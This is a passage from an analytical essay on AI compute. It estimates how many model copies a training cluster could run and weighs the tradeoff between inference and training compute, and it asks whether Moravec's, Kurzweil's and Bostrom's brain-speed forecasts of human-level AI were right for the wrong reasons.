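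The advantage nearly disappears for long documents. With 128,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, Epoch AI's estimate of what the world's chips could produce falls 40-fold. If one rack slows by the same factor, each copy takes up about 7 × 10^14 FLOP/s, close to Carlsmith's figure. But that copy reads 1,280 tokens a second, hundreds of times faster than a person, and operators can avoid some of this computation by keeping the cache between requests.

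A chip's FLOP/s is a poor guide to how many copies of a model it can run, because that number also depends heavily on memory. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### What counts as the same work

Matching a model's tokens to a person's words assumes that both accomplish the same amount. Sometimes a model needs fewer tokens, as in Epoch AI's example of translation, where it can write the answer with far less text than a translator's thinking time would suggest. Models tend to need more tokens on software tasks.

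A fairer comparison counts the operations a model and a brain use on the same task. In METR's tests, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At Epoch AI's figure of 10^11 to 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token, that is between 10^16 and 6 × 10^17 FLOP. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, or 6 to 360 times as many. If the brain runs at 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, it performs only 3.6 × 10^16 FLOP, and the model may use more.

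The comparison favors the model because it includes only tasks that the model can do. A programmer's brain also controls a body, follows what is happening in the room, and could learn a different job. Nobody knows how much of the brain's computation goes into debugging. So the compute needed to run language models does not disprove Moravec's estimate for the whole brain, but it does show that hardware slower than his estimate can do a great deal of paid intellectual work once somebody has trained the model.

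### From one mind to a million copies

In the brain-speed picture, the first human-level machine uses an entire supercomputer to run one mind. Moravec thought nobody would spend $10 million on that, so he waited for the $1,000 version. If a model takes far more computation to train than to run, its developer has a very different machine on the day training ends. The cluster that trained the model can run

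number of copies = cluster speed / speed per copy.

The cluster's speed is the training compute divided by the training time, T. By the usual rules, training takes 6ND FLOP, and a copy that processes r tokens a second needs 2Nr FLOP/s. The number of copies is therefore

6ND / (T × 2Nr) = 3D / (rT).

The size of the model cancels out, because a larger model needs a larger cluster to train it in the same time. What remains is the amount of training data, the training time and the speed of each copy. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, assuming 100 days of training and ten tokens a second:

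3 × (3.3 × 10^13) / (10 × 8.64 × 10^6) = about 1.1 million copies.

The same calculation for other learners, also with 100 days of training, gives very different numbers.

| Learner | What training requires | Copies at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| A program that learns as efficiently as a person | One 32-year lifetime of the brain's computation | About 120 |
| GPT-3 | 300 billion tokens | About 10,000 |
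| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion tokens | About 1.1 million |
| Brain-sized network trained at Chinchilla's ratio | 10^16 tokens, at one token per second of thought | About 3.5 billion |

Even the most efficient learner in the table would start out as more than a hundred copies, because developers can't wait 32 years for a single copy to learn. The less efficiently a program learns, the larger the cluster it needs for training, and the more copies that cluster can run afterwards. Bostrom recognized in 1998 that machines could share what one of them had learned, but his forecast didn't include a training cluster that could run the copies.

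These are upper estimates, since they assume that chips are used as fully when running a model as when training it. Reading also takes computation, so if each copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro reads eight tokens for every one it writes, the number falls to about 130,000. Running even one copy also requires enough chips to hold the whole model in memory. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* notes that developers commonly train frontier models on tens of thousands of GPUs, while running one takes a few dozen. Batching lets those few dozen serve many users at once.

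Epoch AI has also estimated how many workers OpenAI's hardware could replace on tasks that GPT-5 can do. The chips OpenAI used to run models in 2025 could perform about 10^25 FLOP a day. Epoch AI combined that figure with ChatGPT's traffic to estimate around 19 trillion tokens a day. If a person's thinking over eight hours is equivalent to about 240,000 tokens, that would match 80 million workers. Using METR's tasks instead gives 2.4 million to 24 million. The combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

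Dividing the same 10^25 FLOP by the computation a brain does in a day, at 10^15 FLOP/s, gives about 100,000 workers. This is about 70 times smaller than Epoch AI's own estimate of 7 million, not 500 times smaller as Epoch AI says. The comparison also assumes that a brain runs for 24 hours a day and a worker for eight. Using eight hours for both reduces the gap to about 20 times, which is well within the uncertainty about the brain's speed.

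Forecasts for later years are higher. *Counting AGIs*, a survey of such estimates, quotes Davidson as expecting 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* summarises an October 2026 estimate that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could hold 33 million to 171 million agents running frontier models at once.

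Serving this many copies from one machine also changes the economics that led Moravec to expect a wait. A rack that serves 40,000 copies would meet his price of $1,000 per brain even if it cost $40 million. He was right that a machine had to cost less than the person it replaced, but that applies to each copy's share of the cost, because thousands of customers can share one machine.

### Spending more on the answer

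Fewer copies can run if each one has to compute for longer to do good work. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely used reasoning model. It was trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of useful reasoning before it answers. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, includes OpenAI's results on AIME, a mathematics competition. The model's score rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute used to answer.

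A longer chain lets a model break a problem into steps, check them and start again after a mistake. Developers can also run many attempts in parallel. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a hundred independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one correct answer. Someone still has to find that answer among the hundred, which is easy when the answer is a program that must pass a set of tests and hard when it is a business plan. More attempts don't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem.

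Within limits, developers can therefore substitute inference compute for training compute. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos, 2023) studied this tradeoff before reasoning models existed. Sampling many answers and filtering them cut training compute by a factor of ten but required about 30 times as much compute for each answer. Combining several techniques extended the tradeoff to a factor of 100 to 1,000. Ord estimates that ten times as much inference compute usually gives the same benefit as 3 to 10 times as much pretraining.

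*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a later comparison by the AI safety research institute MIRI, includes newer models. It counts the tokens models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models in one group needed 111,300 tokens, while those with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. MIRI gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but these token counts differ by about 1.2.

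Computation increases less than the number of tokens, because a model trained with less compute is usually smaller. If training compute grows with the square of model size, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has about a third of the parameters. Fourteen times as many tokens then take about 4.5 times the computation.

Whether this saves money depends on how much people use the model. On the same assumptions, the saving in training is gone once the larger model would have produced about three quarters as many tokens as it was trained on. For a model trained on 33 trillion tokens, that is about 25 trillion. At GPT-5's estimated 19 trillion tokens a day, the developer would be losing money in less than two days. Paying for more training therefore makes sense for a popular product, and paying for longer answers for a few very hard problems.

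DeepSeek's two V4 models show another limit. Flash has 13 billion active parameters, and its pretraining took about a quarter as much compute as Pro's. With a larger thinking budget, Flash gets results comparable to Pro's on reasoning tasks. It still does worse on the hardest agent tasks and on tests of knowledge, because thinking for longer can't supply facts that a model never learned.

### How developers divide their compute

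In 2024, OpenAI still spent more on compute for developing models than for running them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI compute spend* cites press reports of $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for running models and $1 billion for research compute, the last spread over several years. By 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using about half its compute to run models and half for research and development, including training.

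Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* finds that final training runs account for a small part of spending on research compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. It also notes that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computing operations than of the spending.

Given the tradeoff between training and serving compute, one would expect developers to spend roughly equal amounts on each. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats the rule of thumb that each technique can cut one kind of compute about tenfold by using more of the other. If the exchange is one for one, ten times the training compute cuts the cost of serving customers tenfold. A developer spending $1 billion on training and $100 billion on serving could then spend $10 billion on each and get the same results for a fifth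 of the total. At that rate of exchange, an equal split is always cheapest. If serving compute has to rise 30-fold to cut training compute tenfold, the best share for training is about 60%. OpenAI's roughly even split may be a coincidence, because its research half consists mostly of experiments.

### A total for each problem

Reasoning models have made runtime compute important again, but the relevant quantity is now the total number of operations used on a problem, which the developer using the model chooses. Moravec estimated a rate, the number of operations per second a machine would need to think like a person.

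Suppose Kimi K3 writes a million tokens to solve a problem. That takes about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, which a brain would perform in three and a half minutes at the speed Carlsmith estimates. One copy of K3 would need over eight hours at its reported 32.9 tokens a second. A hundred copies, each making a separate attempt of 10,000 tokens, would finish in five minutes. They would use the same total compute but need a hundred times as many operations per second. Running copies in parallel works only if a short attempt has a fair chance of success, since the copies can't divide up a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before.

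Biology doesn't fix this total. Users of Moonshot AI's K3 can choose low, high or maximum effort, which changes how many tokens the model uses on the same question. A forecaster can't extrapolate hardware trends to the date when they reach the right amount of compute, because that amount depends on the problem and on what the answer is worth.

The choice does affect how human-level AI would arrive. If a model needed a thousand attempts at each task to match an expert, a cluster that could run a million copies would do the work of a thousand experts. For a hard enough problem, a developer might use the whole cluster at once, as in the old picture of a supercomputer running one mind. Ord argues that such costs will limit AI's use because developers must pay them again for every answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the cost of reaching any given level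 of ability falls rapidly. If that continues, the same cluster could soon do the work of many more than a thousand experts.

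## Whether the early forecasts were right for the wrong reasons

A forecaster is right for the wrong reasons when the conclusion is true, but not because of the stated premise. Suppose a passenger sees snow and predicts that the train will be late. If an unrelated signal failure delays the train, the passenger was lucky. If the train is late because the snow kept the driver from getting to work, the passenger had the mechanism wrong but was less lucky, because snow tends to make trains late.

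The brain-speed forecasts could be like either case. They predicted when hardware would reach a certain speed and price and when machines would reach human level, and they included the claim that the hardware would lead to the machines.

### What $1,000 buys

Moravec expected $1,000 to buy 10^14 operations per second in the 2020s, and on arithmetic speed alone he was right. In January 2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 5090, a graphics card, at $1,999. US consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so that is close to Moravec's $1,000 after inflation. The card's peak speed is about 1.05 × 10^14 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers, 2.1 × 10^14 with 16-bit numbers and 1.7 × 10^15 with 4-bit numbers. The shorter numbers are less exact, but neural networks work well with them.

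Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second around 2023. The same card falls short of that by a factor of 12 with 4-bit numbers and 95 with 16-bit ones. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, the recent rate for AI chips, the gap will close between 2031 and 2036. Kurzweil was therefore about 8 to 13 years too early, mostly because his estimate of the brain's computing power was 200 times Moravec's.

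However, the card's peak speed overstates how fast it runs most programs. In the 1998 exchange with Hanson and others, Moravec explained that he took his MIPS figures from benchmarks that test memory as well as calculation, so they were close to the speeds most programs reach. A graphics card approaches its peak only on work that splits into thousands of similar pieces. A desktop processor with 16 cores, each completing four instructions per cycle at 5 gigahertz, executes about 3 × 10^11 instructions per second, which is 300 times too slow.

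Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who took part in the exchange, questioned Moravec's assumption that the cheap machine would be a general-purpose computer. He suggested adding reprogrammable chips to a desktop machine for the heaviest calculations. Moravec agreed that special hardware, such as graphics hardware, sometimes helps, but he thought the advantage might be brief, since ordinary processors had just become fast enough to do the work of modems. In AI the advantage has lasted, so Moravec's forecast was right about the date because of a kind of hardware that he expected to matter less.

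Memory is a bigger problem for his forecast. Nobody yet sells the $1,000 machine he described, with 100 million megabytes of memory as well as 100 million MIPS. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times too little, and can't even hold the 1.4 terabytes of weights in Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The forecasts for supercomputers did better. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers in 2004 for about $6 million and measured over 10^13 operations per second. In 2018, IBM's Summit passed Bostrom's upper figure of 10^17.

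| Hardware forecast | Expected date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: 10^13 operations per second for $10 million | Before 2010 | 2004, for about $6 million |
| Bostrom, 1998: 10^14 on the fastest supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998: 10^17 on the fastest supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 | 2018 |
| Moravec, 1998: 10^14 for $1,000 | 2020s | About 2025 for arithmetic, not yet for memory |
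| Kurzweil: 2 × 10^16 for $1,000 | About 2023 | Not yet |

### The date of human-level AI

Moravec's 1988 book pointed to about 2028 for human-level machines, and Kurzweil named 2029. Neither year has come, so for now we can only compare these dates with current forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. They also think 2027 is the likely year for an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. Both of their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. In October, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put artificial general intelligence two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

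By these standards, 2028 and 2029 look like very good guesses to have made decades earlier, but the standards can change within months. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. They attribute a 1.7-fold speedup to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model, the chance of a speedup that large by November was under 4%.

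The comparison also depends on what human level means. Lifland and colleagues forecast AI that could automate all white-collar work. Moravec predicted machines that would equal people in perception and action as well as reasoning, and his later date of 2040 was for a robot that could move around freely. For intellectual work, 2040 now looks too late, and the less careful date he gave in 1988 looks better. It is not yet clear whether 2040 is a good date for the robot. If the new forecasts are right, Bostrom's 2008 view that superintelligence probably would not arrive by 2033 also looks too cautious.

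Some of the apparent success comes from having many forecasts to choose from. The early hardware dates alone run from 2004 to 2030. If human-level AI had arrived in 2006, Bostrom's lower estimate would now look accurate.

### A brain-speed machine in 2005

By 2005, supercomputers were fast enough to test whether brain-speed hardware is sufficient. In a postscript that year, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, more than Moravec's estimate for the brain. The hardware had arrived within Bostrom's range of dates, but he saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, and in 2008 he still knew of no major one.

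Moravec had a defence, since he never expected anyone to devote such a machine to AI. So suppose that an AI laboratory had been given Blue Gene/L for 10^7 seconds, about four months, and had kept it running at full speed:

(2.6 × 10^14) × 10^7 = 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP.

That is under 1% of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3. At Moravec's figure for the brain's speed, an infant's brain performs about that much in its first ten months. Blue Gene/L was fast enough to do the arithmetic for about 70 copies of GPT-3, each writing ten tokens a second, but training GPT-3 on it would have taken decades.

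| Model | Training compute | Time on Blue Gene/L at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP | 30 minutes |
| GPT-1 (2018) | 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP | 19 hours |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 38 years |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | About 2,600 years |

The test is strong evidence against the idea that programs follow soon after hardware reaches the speed of the brain. A laboratory with that machine in 2005 could have run a useful mind but could not have produced one by today's methods.

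But too little training compute explains only part of the delay. In 2005, Blue Gene/L could have done the arithmetic to train AlexNet in half an hour, seven years before anyone trained it. At the time, researchers were still learning how to train networks with many layers, and they did not yet have AlexNet's huge collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet's developers eventually trained it on two graphics cards that together averaged roughly 10^12 FLOP/s, a hundredth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Cheap machines that researchers could use every day helped deep learning more at that point than a brain-speed supercomputer they couldn't get.

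### Why the dates can still coincide

The date when a cheap chip matches a brain may nevertheless be close to the date when developers can afford enough training. Let n chips of speed S run for t seconds, and let B be the brain's speed. A lifetime is about 10^9 seconds, so the chips deliver

lifetimes of computation = n × (S/B) × (t/10^9).

When one chip matches one brain, S/B equals 1. In 10^7 seconds, or about four months, 100 such chips perform one lifetime of computation, and 10,000 perform 100 lifetimes. Blue Gene/L, treated as one very large chip, performs only 0.026 of a lifetime in the same time.

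Moravec and Bostrom used the same figure for the brain's computing power, but Moravec's forecast was luckier because he assumed a much lower price. Bostrom's forecast was based on the world's fastest supercomputer matching a brain, at which point nobody could buy a thousand such machines. Moravec asked when a $1,000 machine would match a brain. By then, the $10 million that once paid for a single supercomputer would buy 10,000 of these machines, leaving a lot of computing power for training, though Moravec did not choose the price for that reason.

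Bostrom came close to this point in a postscript from 2000. He wrote that estimates of when superintelligence will arrive should depend on how much computing power a sum such as $100 million can buy, rather than on the speed of individual processors. Adjusted for inflation, that sum would buy about 100,000 RTX 5090 cards. Using 16-bit numbers and running without idle time, the cards would perform 2.1 × 10^26 operations in four months, ten times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. By Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, a human brain would need about 2,000 lifetimes to match the cards' total.

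The formula ignores idle time. If the chips achieve only 30% of their peak, 100 of them take over a year to deliver a lifetime of compute. To shorten that time, a developer must buy more chips or wait about three years for better ones.

It also assumes that many chips can share the training. A comment on *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor* gives the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself board games. AlphaZero trained in a few hours because hundreds or thousands of copies played at once, each at an ordinary pace. According to the same comment, more complicated tasks let a developer use larger batches of examples before the extra computation is wasted, so an AI with many skills to learn should be able to use many chips.

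The coincidence is far from guaranteed, because it depends on how much training a capable model needs. The table shows how long a developer with four months for training would have to wait after cheap chips match the brain's computing power, if chip performance at a given price improves by 49% a year.

| Training required | Chips | Speed each chip needs, compared with a brain | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
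| 1 lifetime | 100 | The same | None |
| 1,000 lifetimes | 100 | 1,000 times | 17 years |
| 1,000 lifetimes | 100,000 | The same | None |
| 3 × 10^7 lifetimes, for a brain-sized network at Chinchilla's ratio | 100,000 | 30,000 times | 26 years |
| 10^17 lifetimes, the evolution anchor | 100,000 | 10^14 times | 81 years |

Cheap brain-speed chips and useful AI arrive at about the same time only if training takes little enough computation for a rich buyer to supply it with more chips. Using Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, the models that made AI commercially important took between about 20 and 1,000 lifetimes of computation, which a rich buyer could supply. No early forecaster had evidence for such a number. If useful models had taken as much computation as evolution, cheap brain-speed chips would still have arrived on schedule, but they would have been almost no help in predicting when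 AI would arrive.

Moravec's success was only partly luck, because cheaper computing helped produce both the chips he predicted and the training runs, which he had not foreseen. He was lucky that large buyers could meet the training requirement at about the time his cheap hardware arrived.

### Clusters and language before robots

Most of Moravec's forecast left out large buyers. He told Hanson that the few million dollars spent on AI over several decades would not have been enough to buy one serious supercomputer. Most of those machines were at laboratories that designed nuclear weapons or at the National Security Agency, which used them to break codes. Even the national weather service had to use cheaper ones.

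The weapons laboratories now buy machines for AI. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes US government plans for nine new supercomputers at three national laboratories, including Los Alamos, with funding from technology companies. The largest will have 100,000 Nvidia GPUs. Companies had already built clusters of that size. *The pace of progress 4 years later*, a review of its author's own hardware forecasts, describes an industry in which everyone is scaling up in broadly compatible ways. The author regrets giving too much weight to exotic technologies, since the most ordinary solution to a hardware problem is usually the most likely.

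Moravec did consider a rich sponsor. In 1998 he wrote that "maybe Microsoft or someone else" would greatly increase the computing power available to its researchers. He expected their work to speed up somewhat, but by less than the increase in power. In 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Moravec had the right kind of buyer in mind, and even the right company, but he treated the idea as an aside and kept his forecast date tied to the $1,000 machine.

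Moravec's experience had taught him to distrust large parallel computers. In 1992 he spent a sabbatical at Thinking Machines, a company whose CM-2 linked thousands of tiny processors in a grid. He tried half a dozen ways to fit a robot-mapping program onto a machine with 4,096 processors. They lost so much time communicating that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, the combined speed of two of his desktop workstations. Other robotics groups had spent years building special hardware, and by the time it worked, general-purpose computers had become cheaper. These were good reasons to be sceptical of parallel computers in 1998, but neural network training turned out to suit them much better than his mapping program did.

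He also doubted that neural networks were the best design for robots. He argued that a brain has to work with masses of very slow components, whereas a robot has a fast processor that performs one step after another. More specialised ways of organising control and learning therefore seemed much superior to him. Developers have since made most of their progress with neural networks running on chips that do thousands of calculations at once.

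Abilities also arrived in a different order than forecast. Moravec thought the founders of AI had made a "giant mistake" by trying to copy only the conscious surface of human thought. He thought most human intelligence was unconscious and that engineers would have to build it from the bottom up, as evolution had. He expected robotics companies to lead because a robot has to handle the hard parts of a problem itself, such as getting data from the physical world, while a desktop computer's user can handle them for it. By 2004 the company Seegrid was building self-navigating vehicles with about a billion operations per second of computing power, which *Robot Predictions Evolution* equates with the brainpower of a guppy.

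Language models took a route closer to the one Moravec had rejected, because they learned from text, the written record of conscious thought. They could do much office work without going through the lizard, mouse and monkey stages of his plan. Yet they needed computation and data on at least the scale that he had said intuition required. He was also right that the founders of AI would fail in their attempt to write down the rules of thought on 1 MIPS machines.

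### Whether ability follows computing power

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, used to reject the idea, which he associated with Kurzweil, that human-level AI would emerge once computers matched the brain's cycles. *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) quotes him recalling that he had thought it "one of the stupidest theses I'd ever heard". He used to explain that cycles aren't magical pixie dust, and that researchers might need centuries or millennia to work out what to do with them.

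The Blue Gene/L case supports Aaronson's objection, but his forecast was far worse than Kurzweil's. In a 2009 podcast he told Yudkowsky that human-level AI might plausibly be thousands of years away. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson concludes that he had demanded proof from people who predicted dramatic change but not from those who expected things to stay much the same. One reader commented that Aaronson had been wrong for the right reasons and Yudkowsky right for the wrong ones.

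The best defence of the early forecasters is that beneath their comparison with the brain lay a sounder premise, that AI improves as researchers get more computing power, whatever the exact amount a human-level machine needs. Moravec told Hanson that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of 1998. He had held this view since the 1970s, when it was unorthodox. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of the field, thought existing computers were already sufficient and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. At the time, AI researchers considered Moravec's estimate of 10^12 operations per second horribly pessimistic.

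Moravec was clearly right in that dispute. A 1 MIPS computer would take about 15,000 years to do the operations used to train AlexNet, which only sorts photographs into categories. No number of brilliant researchers could have trained today's models on the computers of 1974, although they might have found a very different method that needed less computation.

Carl Shulman, who wrote with Bostrom about the computation needed to simulate evolution, defended the premise in a comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue. He attributed progress in AI to computing power, human research and time. Computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, and research labour by only a few. More computing power also improves software, because it lets researchers run more experiments and develop methods that work only on a large scale. Shulman therefore thought that forecasters should model all three inputs but give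 most attention to computing power.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that a steady supply of researchers still produces a growing stock of algorithms. Shulman answered that experiments can separate the contributions of hardware and software, and that the evidence tends to favour hardware, though both matter. Kosoy then asked a question whose answer is plainly no: would any reasonable amount of extra computing power let the search methods of old chess programs match AlphaGo, or let ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, compete with GPT-3?

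Some of the experiments Shulman had in mind used chess. Paul Christiano described tests comparing Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship, with a modern program. Modern software would have let someone win that championship while spending about 50 times less on computing, and modern hardware would have cut the spending by a factor of well over a thousand. By this measure hardware mattered more, but the result depends on the level of performance one chooses. If the target is the playing strength of 2015, software looks far more important, because the old programs gain too little from extra computing power to reach it.

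Another commenter, Mark Xu, gave an answer to Kosoy's question that also fits the chess results. Each algorithm improves with more computing power up to some point and then gains little. Old and new algorithms do about equally well with small amounts, but the new ones keep improving for longer. If so, much of the value of a new algorithm comes from letting researchers use more computing power. This fits the history of neural networks well. Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis* describes a strong version of the idea, in which intelligence comes from simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience on a large enough scale. Kosoy doubted that a single smooth relation between computing power and performance would continue across very different algorithms, and Xu's account doesn't guarantee that it would.

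Even if the premise is true, it doesn't provide a date, because a forecaster also has to know how much computing power is enough. Kosoy pointed out in 2021 that computers had already passed Moravec's threshold without reaching human-level AI. Jacob Cannell agreed with Shulman about hardware and thought Yudkowsky had caricatured Moravec, but he conceded that most of the uncertainty was now in the algorithms. He argued that chips were approaching the physical limits on efficient computing and that the brain was at best already at those limits, so hardware had matched the brain or soon would. A forecaster who accepts this argument can no longer get a date from the growth of hardware.

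Astral Codex Ten credits Cotra with the right premise, since AI did improve through more computation after 2020, but she misjudged the rate of algorithmic progress, which helped make her forecast about twenty years too late. The premise is more useful for ruling dates out than for predicting them. Moravec could use it to argue that the AI of the 1970s had no chance of succeeding, whatever its programmers did.

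Christiano added that critics should say what they would have used instead. He thought forecasts based on biology had done fairly well compared with the alternatives. Aaronson's figure of thousands of years and most AI experts' failure to predict the success of neural networks after 2012 both support this view. A crude method can be the best one available, but that doesn't help us tell whether its successes were luck.

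### Kurzweil's unchanged dates

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his forecasts of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity, when he expects people to merge with far more powerful machines. He discusses deep learning and language models much more than he did in his early work, but his reasoning still relies on the exponential growth of computation per dollar.

That growth has continued through several changes of hardware since he first charted it. *122 Years of Moore's Law Tesla AI Update* (2021), an updated version of his chart, switches from Intel's processors to Nvidia's because Nvidia won the market for neural networks, and also includes Google's specialised AI chips. The continuity is impressive, but the chart measures how much computation a dollar buys and doesn't estimate how much training a human-level machine needs.

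In 2001 Kurzweil thought the most compelling route to human-level AI was to scan the brain and copy its design. Developers have instead made their progress by training networks on text. If his forecast of 2029 had depended on progress in brain scanning, this change of route should have changed the date. Kurzweil can reply that he always relied on computing power and left the route open, but then he needs another reason to think the programs would be ready in 2029 rather than ten years earlier or later.

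Aaronson acknowledges that Kurzweil was one of the few people who predicted what happened, but considers dates like 2045 too precise to have come from any sound method. The AI researcher Peter Norvig, commenting on the same essay, was less sure what to conclude. He thought Kurzweil often did little more than assume that an exponential curve would continue. But many of the predictions had come true, and Kurzweil's record was better than Norvig's, so Norvig had gradually come to lean towards Kurzweil's view.
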